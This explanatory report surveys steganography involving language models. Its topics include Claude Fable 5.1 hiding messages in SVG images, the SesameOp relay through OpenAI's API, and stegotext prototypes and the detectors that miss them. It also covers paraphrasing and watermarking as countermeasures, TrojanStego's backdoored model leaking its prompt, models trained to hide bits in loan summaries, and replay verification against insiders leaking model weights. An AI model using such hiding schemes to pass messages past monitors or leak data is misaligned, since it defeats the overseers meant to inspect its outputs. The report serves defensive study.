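In October 2026, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues tested a much simpler kind of hiding. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 fifty short messages and asked it to hide each one in a picture, without telling it how. They reported the experiment in *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, and Dellinger (2026) brought it to a wide audience in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*. No person was trying to keep a secret, but the results are informative about how detectable hidden messages are.

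Fable wrote the pictures as SVG, a format that describes shapes in code. In 33 of the 50, it used the heights of objects to represent letters, and 23 of those pictures were night skylines with one building per letter. In another picture, the heights of forty stars spelled "The monster acts on the moonshine module". Forty characters from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space amount to about 190 bits, or 24 bytes, less than a tenth of what Pulsar hides in one picture. But compression should barely affect the message, because the positions of the stars don't depend on exact colour values.

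This method uses no key, so anyone who notices the pattern can read the message. New sessions of Fable, which saw only the finished pictures, recovered 39 of the 50 messages (78%), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 (88%). Dellinger reports that the models were told to look for a message and could use programming tools. One user who tried the example with the stars had to give both models leading prompts before they found anything. The recovery rates therefore measure how well a model can decode a picture it already has reason to suspect. A platform would also need to know how often a model finds such messages without a hint, and how often it reports a message in a picture that has none.

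## What is known about actual use

No AI company or government seems to have publicly confirmed a case in which someone hid a message in a language model's text. In the confirmed incidents, spies and a thief hid data in ordinary pictures, and an intruder used an AI provider's servers to pass on commands that no model wrote. Researchers have built working prototypes that hide messages in text that a model generates, and have proposed extensions that nobody seems to have built.

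### Confirmed cases: secrets in ordinary pictures

In June 2010 the FBI arrested ten people suspected of working secretly for Russia, most of them on long-term undercover assignments. The US Department of Justice announced the charges in *Ten Alleged Secret Agents Arrested in the United States* (2010). All ten soon pleaded guilty, according to the department's *Ten Russian Agents Plead Guilty and Are to Be Removed from the United States* (2010), and the United States exchanged them for four prisoners held in Russia.

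According to a criminal complaint quoted in The Register's *Russian spy ring bust uncovers tech toolkit* (2010), Russia's foreign intelligence service gave its agents a program for hiding text in pictures, which they also used to extract messages from pictures they downloaded from websites. The pictures looked "wholly unremarkable to the naked eye", but a search in New Jersey led investigators to more than a hundred hidden messages.

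The FBI discovered these messages through a physical search, not by inspecting pictures on the web. Claburn (2010), in *11 Alleged Russian Secret Agents Charged*, explains that agents secretly searched a New Jersey home in 2005 and found a 27-character password that one of the defendants had written down. With the password and the spies' own program, investigators could read the messages. The guilty pleas concerned the conspiracy, not the software, so this account of the method rests on the FBI's complaint and was never tested at trial.

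The evidence against Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer who stole turbine designs from General Electric (GE), was tested at trial. Judge Nardini set out the facts in *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the federal appeals court decision that upheld the conviction. In July 2018 Zheng encrypted 40 files about turbine seals on his work computer, embedded them in a picture of a sunrise, and emailed the picture to his private address with the subject line "nice view". The original complaint, quoted in Code and Dagger's *Engineer Allegedly Hid Stolen Files in Sunset Photo*, calls the picture a sunset and says that someone who routinely monitored GE's email "would only have seen a photograph" unless they knew where in the file to look.

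GE caught Zheng by recording his screen. In November 2017, while investigating something else, the FBI learned that he had given a talk at a Chinese university that might have contained GE's secrets, and it alerted the company. GE found more than 400 encrypted files on his computer and installed software that recorded his screen whenever he used the encryption program. About three weeks later, it recorded him making the sunrise picture. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and the Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage* reports that the judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison.

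The trial evidence also included three earlier pictures with hidden files, one of bamboo shoots and two of something mechanical. Zheng had emailed them out of GE in June and October 2017, before the FBI alerted the company. The judgment contains no sign that anyone noticed at the time.

Neither case involved generative AI, but both show that people hide messages when they expect to be watched, and that the pictures can pass inspection for months or years. In both cases, investigators found nothing until they had a suspect and access to that person's computer.

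### A confirmed case: an AI service as a mailbox

The clearest incident involving an AI company is SesameOp, a program that let an intruder secretly control computers inside an organisation. Microsoft described it in November 2025. The intruder stored encrypted commands in OpenAI's Assistants API, a service that programmers use to build their own assistants. The compromised machines collected the commands from there and posted encrypted results back.

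Microsoft's incident response team discovered SesameOp in July 2025 while responding to a break-in. The intruders had been inside the network for several months. The team found that the intruders had tampered with ordinary programming tools, so it looked for other tools loading unusual files, and one of those files led it to SesameOp. The team concluded that the aim was long-term espionage, but did not name the victim or the intruders.

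Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which identified and disabled an API key and an account that the intruder had apparently used. The companies' review confirmed that the account had made only a limited number of API calls and had not used any OpenAI models or other services. The AI service therefore only relayed the messages, and no model wrote them. An online document store could have relayed them too.

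The victim's network monitor would have shown only connections to a well-known AI provider. OpenAI could have seen the stored messages but not read them. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that the intruder tried to disguise them as ordinary text. SesameOp thus hid its traffic among legitimate traffic, without using steganography in the messages. Microsoft advises other organisations to list which programs on their machines contact OpenAI and how often, which could expose such a channel even if nobody can read the messages.

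Other attackers have used AI services in ways that are easy to mistake for hidden messages. Akamai, a network security company, later found malware that, like SesameOp, disguises its traffic among requests to an AI service. LAMEHUG, malware that asks a language model to write commands for collecting files, did depend on the model's words, but they were not secret. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes how researchers intercepted the model's answers and could read the commands directly. The malware sent the stolen files to the attackers' server over an ordinary connection. Google has reported malware that similarly requests code from its Gemini models while running, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026).

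### Working prototypes

In 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point showed that AI assistants with web browsing could also serve as relays, though at the time they had seen no active campaign use them this way.

*Passing Covert Messages on Public Platforms* (Bauer, Howes and colleagues, 2021) describes an academic prototype that hides messages in text written by a language model. It is meant to let two people communicate without any visible contact. The sender publishes a post that anyone can read, and the recipient finds it among everyone else's posts and extracts the message, an arrangement spies call a dead drop. The platform doesn't cooperate and should not notice. The paper assumes a monitor who can read every post but does not alter or delete any.

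The prototype encrypts the message, then uses arithmetic coding with the smallest version of GPT-2 to turn the result into text. Bauer and colleagues tested it on Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. They hid 1,000 random 40-byte messages, and the recipient's program recovered all of them. Encoding and decoding typically took about five seconds each on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. One message in eight took longer because the recipient's program first split the text into the wrong tokens. The recipient also has to find the right post. Finding it among 99 real Mastodon posts took about 13 seconds with a short marker that only someone with the key can recognise, and 36 minutes without it.

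These posts did not yet resemble what people write on Mastodon, so Bauer and colleagues trained the model further on real news posts from the site. One resulting stegotext reads "The dystopian fantasy of robotic warfare may soon become a reality", which could pass for a headline. Another connects Burger King with pancreatic cancer cells. The extra training made the posts harder to detect but reduced the capacity from more than four bits per token to 1.88. At that rate, a 40-byte message and the data that the system adds to it would need about 200 tokens, probably too many for a single Mastodon post.

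Bauer and colleagues tested several detectors on 1,000 of these stegotexts and 1,000 real news posts. A detector trained only on real posts did little better than guessing. The best detector, trained on 10,000 stegotexts from exactly the same model, caught 22% of the stegotexts when its false-alarm rate was set to 0.1%. One trained on stegotexts from the original GPT-2 caught 7%. On a platform where ten posts in 10,000 contain hidden messages, the best detector would flag about twelve posts, two of them correctly. These percentages are rough, since a 0.1% false-alarm rate in this test corresponds to one of the 1,000 real posts.

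A monitor that looks for suspicious accounts does better if the senders hide messages often. Bauer and colleagues simulated 10,000 users, of whom 100 used the system. Each user made 100 posts.

| Share of a sender's posts that hide something | Senders found, out of 100 | Innocent users flagged, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 1,029 |
| 5% | 67 | 2,439 |
| 10% | 78 | 1,540 |
| 40% | 99 | 87 |

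The simulation gives the monitor one advantage by using a different threshold in each row. A real monitor would not know how often the senders hide something, so it could not choose the best threshold in advance.

Bauer and colleagues also exposed a flaw in some earlier schemes. A monitor who has the model but not the key can try to decode every post. Schemes that let the model use only its more likely words can never produce many of the sentences people write, so decoding fails on those sentences but always works on stegotexts. With the strictest limits they tried, decoding failed on all 1,000 real posts, so the test would have separated them perfectly from stegotexts. They designed their own system so that every real post in the test could also be decoded.

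The prototype proves that a hidden message can get from sender to recipient through a public platform, but not that anyone has used such a system for a real secret. The detection results are also dated, since the smallest GPT-2 is far behind current models and all the posts without hidden messages came from before chatbots were common. Assemblage, the system for AI-generated pictures described earlier, provides the same grade of evidence.

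### A proposal

Bauer and colleagues also proposed a courier service for two people who use different platforms. The courier would read a stegotext on one platform and translate it into a form that suits the other, preferably without learning the message. Neither person would have to know which platform the other uses. The message would again be hidden in text written by the model. The service is only a plan, and they list problems it would have to solve, such as what the two people must share with the courier and how much hidden information the posts could hold.

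### Why no case has come to light

AI companies publish reports about the abuse they find, and OpenAI's describe abuse other than hidden messages. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases of social engineering, covert influence operations and cyber threats. The case studies listed in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about scams, influence operations and the targeting of individuals, and none of their headings refers to hidden messages.

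One explanation is that simpler channels work well enough. OpenAI's October 2025 report found that attackers were adding AI to their existing ways of working "rather than building new workflows around AI". SesameOp fits this pattern, since its operator had an account with a leading AI company and used it as a mailbox, because encryption and a respectable destination were enough. Zheng apparently hid files only where GE might look. He also sent GE files from his private address to his nephew and business partner in China, which the judgment describes simply as attachments.

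Generated text is also a poor way to move large files. At the rate given earlier for Llama-2-7b, hiding a one-megabyte file would take more than two million tokens, enough for over a dozen novels. A thief with forty engineering files has little reason to generate that much text, or to set up the same model and prompt at both ends, if they can hide the files in a photograph instead.

The method makes more sense for someone who has to send short messages on a channel where encryption or pictures would attract attention, such as a dissident in a country that blocks encrypted messaging. Such a person would not normally appear in company reports on scams and cyberattacks, so those reports contain little evidence about this kind of use.

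The other explanation is that people do use stegotext and nobody sees it. This is consistent with both the mathematics and the limits of detectors. Even if an AI company examined all its own traffic perfectly, it would miss the use of open-weight models on private computers, because that use sends the company no traffic.

A hidden message can become public even if nobody detects it in the text. A written-down password gave away the Russian agents, and activity on a computer screen gave away Zheng. Investigators could expose users of language models in the same ways. If each operation had a 1% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, there would be a 37% chance that none of a hundred operations became public. It would take about 300 operations to bring that chance below 5%, or about 30 if each had a 10% chance of becoming public. Nobody knows the true figure, but the lack of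 public cases is better evidence against widespread use than against use by a few careful people.

The lack of recently reported cases is also weaker evidence against actual use than it may seem. The FBI had the Russian agents' password in 2005, and the public learned of it in 2010. If an intelligence service discovered stegotexts from a language model in 2024, it could still have good reasons to keep them secret.

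Network intruders and people who steal company files have not been caught using stegotext. On this evidence, the better explanation is that they use simpler channels. There is hardly any evidence either way for spies and dissidents who send short messages.

Seized computers could help settle the matter. A person who hides messages with a language model needs software, a key and usually a copy of the model, and forensic examiners could look for all three. They would have to report how many devices they checked and what they found. If they checked many devices from people who had gone to great lengths to communicate secretly, and found only encrypted messaging apps and altered photographs, that would support the view that simpler channels suffice. Finding stegotext software whose output had passed a monitor for years would show that successful use can go undetected. Court testimony, defectors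 and declassified files could provide the same kind of evidence.

Platforms could also test how well their monitors detect hidden messages. A test team could plant stegotexts from current models among ordinary posts without telling the monitors. If the monitors found and confirmed most of the planted messages but no real ones, real ones would probably be rare on that platform. If they missed nearly all of the planted messages, their failure to find a real one would be very weak evidence that real ones are rare.

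## What a platform can do when it cannot find the message

A platform can stop a hidden message without finding it. If the platform rewords every text that passes through, the recipient's program will usually decode nonsense, while innocent readers may notice nothing. Postal censors once reworded telegrams by hand for this reason, and a language model can now do it automatically. In tests, even small changes destroyed messages hidden by the schemes with the strongest security proofs. Rewriting did little against messages hidden in a text's meaning, and rewriting heavy enough to disturb simpler patterns distorted about one text in six. Platforms also have milder options, such as watermarks, access limits and licence terms, but these do little against a sender who runs a private model.

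### Why small changes do so much damage

Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, imagine a dictatorship that holds a copy of every citizen's encryption key. Two people could still hide a bit in the choice of ciphertext for a letter, as in Simmons's treaty example, if they share a second key that the state doesn't have. The state can remove any hidden bit, without knowing whether there is one, by decrypting every letter and encrypting it again. This leaves the text of the letter unchanged.

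Rewording ordinary text similarly disrupts a hidden message by replacing the word choices that carried it, ideally without changing the text's meaning. As with the token mismatches described earlier, a single changed word can make the recipient's program calculate the wrong probabilities for everything that follows.

Yan, Meng and Murawaki (2026) measured this in *Anchored Sliding Window* by changing tokens at random in texts of up to 512 tokens. With two changes, the recipient could calculate the right probabilities at only 35% of positions, and with three changes, at 25%. These figures are close to the average share of a text that comes before the first random change, which is a third when there are two changes and a quarter when there are three.

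Repeating a hidden message does not protect it from changes to the text. In *STEAD*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Discop to hide messages in which every bit appeared twenty times. They then replaced a tenth of the tokens, inserted three and deleted three. The recipient recovered less than 3% of the message, because the copies after the first change were unreadable too.

Some platforms may already disrupt hidden messages unintentionally. *Semantic Steganography* (2024) reports that recipients could not decode most of the stegotexts that reached them through social networks. But the prototype by Bauer and colleagues delivered all 1,000 of its test messages over Mastodon, so the damage depends on the platform and the scheme.

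### Cleaning and rewriting

The mildest form of disruption is normalisation, which standardises how a text is stored and displayed without changing its words. A program can delete invisible characters, reduce double spaces to single ones, and replace a Cyrillic "а" with the Latin letter that looks the same. This removes any message that depends on those features. It does little harm to innocent users, but the program has to keep the invisible characters that have legitimate uses, for instance in Persian spelling and combined emoji. Normalisation has no effect on a message hidden in the choice of words.

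To disrupt a message hidden in the choice of words, a platform has to have a model it trusts rewrite the text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a hidden message this removes and how much damage it does in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They were mainly interested in messages that AI models might hide by themselves, but a rewrite affects a hidden pattern in the same way whether a person or a model put it there.

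Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and to hide one bit in each summary, indicating whether the applicant was English or Welsh. They tried six ways of hiding it, two in the layout, two in the wording and two in the meaning. A second model then rewrote 1,000 summaries of each kind, following either mild instructions to keep all the details or heavy instructions to break up every possible hiding place while preserving the meaning. The table gives the percentage of bits the recipient read correctly. Before rewriting it was 100%, and guessing would give 50%.

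| What carries the hidden bit | Bits read correctly after mild rewriting | Bits read correctly after heavy rewriting | Meaning preserved by mild rewriting | Meaning preserved by heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or in lower case | 100 | 61 | 98 | 88 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96 | 74 | 96 | 88 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84 | 38 | 95 | 76 |
| Active or passive sentences | 50 | 52 | 100 | 84 |
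| Neutral or sceptical tone, with invented gaps in the file | 100 | 95 | 97 | 81 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100 | 100 | 94 | 86 |

Mild rewriting eliminated only one of the six patterns. Removing the first two hardly required a language model, since a simple program that gave every heading and list the same format would have removed them completely. The score of 38% is worse than guessing, probably because the rewriter tended to swap "job" and "employment". A recipient who realised this could do better by inverting the signal.

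The sender can also get a partly damaged bit through by repeating it. If errors are independent and equally common for both values, a majority vote over 21 summaries with the list pattern would be right about 99% of the time even after heavy rewriting, so rewriting would only slow the channel.

Neither rewriter had much effect on the last two patterns, because the hidden bit was part of what the summary said about the applicant. Anwar and colleagues point out that any paraphrase that preserves the meaning must also preserve the bit, so a better rewriter would not help.

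Heavy rewriting preserved the meaning of 84% of the summaries, compared with 97% for mild rewriting. The heavy rewriter made some serious errors, such as changing annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly ones and "12 years" to "a decade and a half". It also made exact figures vague, which tended to hide the bad news in an application. In a separate test on 2,000 summaries with no hidden bit, a model using the rewritten versions correctly rejected 59% of the cases that called for rejection, down from 67%.

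These percentages depend on the text and on the model that rewrites it. Loan summaries contain many figures that a rewrite can get wrong, and the rewriter was an open model with 30 billion parameters, much less capable than the best current models. The same model also judged whether its rewrites kept the meaning, and it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

Anwar and colleagues did not test the schemes that hide bits in the random choice of each token, which are the hardest to detect. Messages hidden this way are also among the easiest to destroy, because a few changed tokens ruin most of the message. Mild rewriting should be enough, since even the mild rewriter in their tests replaced between 27% and 54% of the pairs of neighbouring words.

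In a further experiment, they trained a rewriter to expose a hidden message instead of erasing it. The texts recorded a series of coin flips in code words, with "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. After training, the rewriter put nearly all the hidden information into a form that a reader without the code could use. However, to check that the information was still there, the training relied on a model that already knew the code, and a platform has no such model when a stranger uses a secret key.

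### Schemes designed to survive changes

Because rewriting threatens most schemes, some researchers have designed schemes to withstand it. The results so far suggest that these schemes must give up some capacity, some security or both.

STEAD, by Qi and colleagues, hides fewer bits in the text so that the message can survive editing. It carries 33 to 84 bits per 1,000 tokens, about 1% of the entropy of the model's choices. A 128-bit message would take roughly 1,500 to 3,900 tokens, compared with 36 at the rate given earlier for Llama-2-7b. STEAD recovered more than 80% of the bits after a program had replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms. The same replacements made the ordinary schemes in the comparison almost useless. In the test that Discop failed, STEAD recovered 83% of the bits. Its text also keeps the model's distribution, and three detectors did no better than guessing.

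The proof of STEAD's robustness covers much less than these tests. Only if the monitor changes no more than about 0.3% of the tokens, or one token in a text of 512, does it guarantee that the recipient can read the message. Beyond that, the share of correct bits declines gradually. The harshest realistic test replaced 30% of the words with synonyms. Qi and colleagues did not test a full paraphrase, which also changes the order and structure of sentences.

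Yan, Meng and Murawaki's scheme withstands edits better than ordinary schemes, but its messages are easier to detect. The model is given only the prompt, a short filler and the last few tokens, so a changed word affects only the tokens just after it. With a window of ten tokens, three random changes left 94% of positions unaffected, compared with 25% for ordinary schemes. The scheme hid 1.0 to 1.6 bits per token, at least about as many as an ordinary scheme on the same model. But the text is less natural because the model generates each token without most of the text before it. A detector was right 75% of the time about the best version and about 82% of the time about simpler ones, compared with 56% for the ordinary scheme.

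The robustness tests replaced, inserted or deleted single tokens, but none paraphrased the text. They measured how many positions kept the right probabilities, not how many messages could still be recovered. A full paraphrase would leave few runs of ten tokens intact, so the scheme would probably fail.

Perry and colleagues designed two schemes to survive paraphrasing. The first hides bits in the choice of words, and they report that it recovered about 90% or more of them when up to 20% of the text had changed. The second hides bits in the meaning of a passage, which a program represents as a list of numbers. It withstood changes to half of the text and, they report, paraphrasing. It also needed only a hundredth as many tokens per bit as the first and cost less than a cent per hidden byte. Qi and colleagues object that this work neglects whether a monitor could detect the messages.

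Somebody can also secretly train a model to leak the contents of its prompt through its choice of words. *TrojanStego* (2025) describes such a model, based on Llama 8B. Decoding from a later point in its output still recovered about 96% to 98% of the bits correctly, so disrupting only the beginning would not stop the leak. The paper concludes that stopping it takes significant paraphrasing.

If a platform fully rewrites people's text, this should stop messages hidden in the wording, including STEAD's, although this still needs testing. Rewriting cannot reliably stop messages hidden in the meaning without changing what people said.

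### What a watermark adds

Google and Anthropic now watermark the text their models write. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* announced in May 2024 that the company was adding a text watermark to its Gemini app and website. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that every Claude model launched in the European Union since 2 August 2026 watermarks its text, wherever people use the model. Anthropic has since extended the watermark to older models, but six of them may not carry it reliably if a programmer changes the settings that control how random the output is.

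Both companies use versions of Tournament sampling, a method described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). The program draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. A function that depends on a secret key and the last few tokens gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, and the higher-scoring candidate in each pair wins. The program then pairs the winners and scores them with a new function, repeating this until one token is left. Watermarked text therefore has unusually high scores on average, which anyone with the key can check without running the model.

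A high score from the watermark detector shows that the provider's model probably helped produce the text. It is not evidence of a hidden message, and a low score does not rule one out. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the mark contains nothing that identifies a user and cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. The detector also works poorly on short passages and on facts or code that leave little choice of wording. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers do not have to add a watermark.

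A watermark could still help a monitor indirectly. If most machine-written text on a channel comes from a few commercial assistants, most of it should be watermarked. An unmarked text that reads like a chatbot's may then come from a private model, which the best hiding schemes generally need. But this is weak evidence, because a text may also seem unmarked if it is short, heavily edited or from a provider that doesn't use watermarks. A platform would also need every provider's detector. Anthropic currently offers its own to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, and to some companies that have to check their own Claude output, but its list doesn't include social networks.

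A watermark and a hidden message both use the model's freedom to choose among words. If a choice offers one bit of entropy, that bit can carry part of the message or add to the watermark, but not both. If someone who controls the random draw uses half of the choices for each, the watermark's average signal falls by half, and the detector needs about four times as much text to be equally reliable.

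Dathathri and colleagues found signs of the same limit when they studied the watermark alone. Each round of the tournament uses some of the available entropy, so later rounds add less to the watermark. Their usual setting also made answers to the same prompt somewhat more alike. There seems to be no published measurement of how much a message and a deployed watermark interfere with each other.

Ordinary users of a watermarked chatbot do not control the random draw that picks each token, so they cannot hide bits token by token. They can still ask for several answers and send the one that encodes the bits they want to send. That answer still carries the watermark. But each answer can encode only a few bits, so all but very short messages would take a great many requests.

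Rewriting and watermarking also interfere with each other. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly weaken its own. A platform that rewrote everything to erase hidden messages would also erase or weaken these watermarks. If its rewriter added a watermark, it would also mark human-written text as AI-generated.

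### Accounts, access and licences

A platform can take some measures that don't involve the text, such as limiting how much a new account may post or looking into accounts with odd posting habits. An AI provider can see more than a social network can, because it sees every request for an answer. Someone who hides bits by choosing among complete answers has to request about two answers for each one-bit choice and about eight for each three-bit choice. Many honest users also ask for a dozen versions of a slogan, so repeated requests are a reason to look more closely but don't prove that someone is hiding a message.

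Providers can also withhold the probabilities of individual tokens, which most hiding schemes need both to hide a message and to recover it. Yan and colleagues note in their survey that schemes that use only a chatbot's ordinary interface convey the message less reliably. Withholding the probabilities inconveniences honest developers, who use them to measure how certain a model is. It also doesn't affect open-weight models, so it mainly keeps a provider's own service from becoming a convenient tool for hiding messages.

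Developers of open-weight models instead try to control their use through licences. Meta's licences for Llama and a family of licences called OpenRAIL forbid certain kinds of deception, such as presenting a model's output as human writing. Yan and colleagues call these licences an "unlikely existential threat" to research on hiding messages in text, because such deception is central to that research.

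The threat of enforcing a model's licence mainly deters people who work in the open, such as a university or charity that publishes a tool for evading censorship. A spy can ignore the licence, because nobody can enforce it against a user they have not found. The rule against passing off the model's output as human also doesn't cover every case. A shop whose help desk openly uses a chatbot doesn't break that rule, even if the chatbot's answers contain hidden messages.

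### The case against heavy measures

The first objection to rewriting every message is that it would affect many innocent people. On the platform from an earlier section, ten messages in a million hide something. At the error rates Anwar and colleagues measured, mild rewriting would change the meaning of about 30,000 of those million messages, and heavy rewriting about 160,000. Rewriting might damage casual messages less than loan summaries, but a wrong date or dose in a private message can do real harm, and the sender might never learn that the platform caused it.

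Rewriting only the messages that a detector flags would do less damage. With the detector assumed in that example, the platform would rewrite about 10,000 messages and distort some 1,600 of them, but still disrupt nine or ten of the hidden ones. An innocent user who gets a slightly reworded message is also better off than one who loses an account. But this works only against schemes that a detector can catch. The platform would have to rewrite everything or pick messages at random against a perfect scheme on a channel full of chatbot text.

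Suspicion can also do harm even when the platform changes nothing. Dathathri and colleagues warn that programs trained to recognise machine writing may wrongly flag some groups more often, such as people writing in a second language. Watermarks avoid that mistake but can cause others. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with text marked as AI-written. Anthropic replies that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but confirms that a translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. A platform that treated the mark as grounds for suspicion would therefore do the most harm to people who need a translation to take part.

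The most serious objection to removing hidden messages is that some people hide them because their government punishes them for speaking openly. Kaptchuk and colleagues proposed Meteor for these people, since a censor can recognise encrypted messages and block them. Perry and colleagues write that in some countries people can lose their lives merely for using encryption. For them, a hidden message may be the only safe one. A program that removes hidden messages to protect a company's secrets would work equally well for a state silencing its critics. Qi and colleagues assume that the opponent who alters the text might be a social network or an email provider acting on government policy.

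Both teams expect even such an opponent to hold back. Perry and colleagues cite research finding that complete censorship increases protests and is extremely expensive, and they argue that citizens who noticed the state distorting their everyday messages might rebel. Qi and colleagues add that internet companies have a business reason not to alter their users' messages. These arguments apply to obvious distortion but are weaker when few people notice the rewriting, and rewriters are improving.

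Platforms can partly justify altering text to disrupt hidden messages. They already compress pictures, block spam and strip out harmful code, and removing stray invisible characters is no more intrusive. They can also limit rewriting to text that is nobody's personal speech, such as the answers of a company's own chatbot. The company is entitled to choose those words and can check afterwards that the figures are still correct. Platforms can also argue that a channel that carries a dissident's hidden messages will carry a thief's too, because nobody without the key can tell them apart.

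That last argument is correct, but a platform that closes the channel to thieves also closes it to dissidents. It therefore has to decide whether to rewrite messages based on the channel, not the person using it. A bank has good grounds to rewrite what its chatbot sends to customers, but a public messaging service has much weaker grounds to rewrite private letters when it would distort tens of thousands of them to stop ten messages whose purpose it does not know. Telling users about the rewriting would be more honest, but showing them the original wording would also deliver the hidden message. A service with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read the text, would have to remove that protection for everyone before it could rewrite anything.

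## Insiders who hide data in a model's served outputs

Someone who controls the server that runs a language model could hide stolen data, even the model itself, in the answers it sends to customers. Unlike a social network or a censor, the model's owner can check for such data by running the model again with the same prompt and the same random numbers, then comparing the two results token by token. In tests, this method, called replay verification, detected fast leaks within a few answers but missed some slower ones. Leaks that slow are usually impractical for stealing a large model, but they could still carry an encryption key.

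### Stealing a model through its answers

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so the weights of a leading model would be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has taken over an inference server, a machine that holds the weights and generates the answers. The attacker may be an employee or a hacker who broke in. This section counts both as insiders because both can decide what the server sends out.

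Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that a model's weights are very large files, unlike emails or source code, so a company might prevent their theft by capping the total data that leaves its servers. According to Rinberg and colleagues, Anthropic already limits outgoing data. But the cap has to allow the answers customers pay for, which can amount to hundreds of gigabytes a day.

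The danger of a leak depends on its speed. If an attacker controlled 10,000 servers and each leaked a different ten-thousandth of the weights, the theft could be over before anyone reacted. A leak that takes days or weeks gives the security team time to respond. At 1% of the weights per month, the theft would take more than eight years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. Monitoring therefore doesn't have to stop every leak, as long as an insider has to leak the weights that slowly to avoid detection.

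### Repeating the run

Unlike most monitors of a chatbot, the model's owner can know exactly what text to expect, as the host country did in Simmons's treaty example. The "random" numbers that pick the tokens come from a seed, so the model, prompt, settings and seed together determine, in principle, a single correct output.

Replaying the generation with the same model and seed makes even a perfect hiding scheme detectable. Such a scheme has zero divergence from the model's ordinary output, so no statistical test of the text can expose it. But the hidden message has influenced some of the choices that the seed alone should have determined, so the replay will differ from the served output at some of them. Customers and outside platforms cannot run this check unless they have the model and the seed.

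Rinberg and colleagues propose that a gateway between the customers and the inference server should record every prompt, answer, seed and model version. A separate trusted machine, the verifier, then checks a random sample of these records. It reads the prompt and the served answer in one pass, which gives the model's scores for the next token at every position, and works out which token the seed should have produced there. It does not regenerate the answer, because a single different token would lead to a different continuation. The single pass is also typically three to ten times faster than generating the text.

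Many systems pick tokens with the Gumbel-Max trick. The program uses the seed to generate a random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds each number to that token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that over many seeds each token is picked as often as its probability requires. With any one seed, the choice is fixed. The table applies this to the Oslo example, with made-up random numbers.

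| Next word | Probability | Score (natural logarithm of the probability) | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 1/2 | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 |
| wet | 1/4 | −1.39 | 0.82 | −0.57 |
| mild | 1/8 | −2.08 | 0.30 | −1.78 |
| clear | 1/8 | −2.08 | −0.40 | −2.48 |

"Wet" has the highest total, so it is the prescribed token, the one an honest server should have sent. If the server sent another word, the verifier records a mismatch.

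### Telling rounding errors from tampering

Honest servers also produce mismatches, because rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost in rounding and the result is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the program always took the most probable token.

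In the Oslo example, "wet" beats "cold" by only 0.02, so a small rounding error could reverse the result. "Clear" is 1.91 behind "wet", and rounding is very unlikely to close that gap. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, scores each served token by how far it falls behind the prescribed token, so the prescribed token itself scores zero. Rinberg and colleagues use the same gap to estimate the likelihood that rounding errors of a certain size would have produced the served token. They set the threshold for suspicion by scoring innocent traffic.

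More than 98% of tokens matched in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, and where a token differed, there were usually only two or three plausible candidates. A single token is weak evidence, so the researchers averaged the scores of many. They were looking for faulty or dishonest service, not hidden messages, but one test resembles a leak because the server used the wrong seed, so its random choices came from somewhere other than the agreed source. On two models with eight billion parameters each, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect this reliably.

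Rarer deviations were harder to find. In another test, the program picked at random from the model's top two choices for one token in a hundred. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, the verifier could not use the average score to distinguish this fault from innocent differences between types of hardware, but it could use a score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps. Detection also improved when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server.

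Karvonen and colleagues also designed a check that compares the model's internal calculations and can recognise a heavily compressed model from just two tokens. It would not find a hidden message, because it confirms that the right model processed the text but not that the words came from the model's own random draw.

Replay verification could reveal bugs as well as leaks, so a provider has reason to use it even if it never expects a theft. For example, Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug in its service had gone unnoticed for weeks. The bug sometimes stopped the program from picking the most likely token, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts.

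### A ceiling on what can leak

Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most data that any insider could hide in tokens the verifier would accept, rather than testing particular attacks. A position where the verifier would accept only the prescribed token can carry no hidden data. A position with two acceptable tokens can carry at most one bit, and one with eight can carry at most three. The sum over all positions limits every hiding method, including ones not yet invented.

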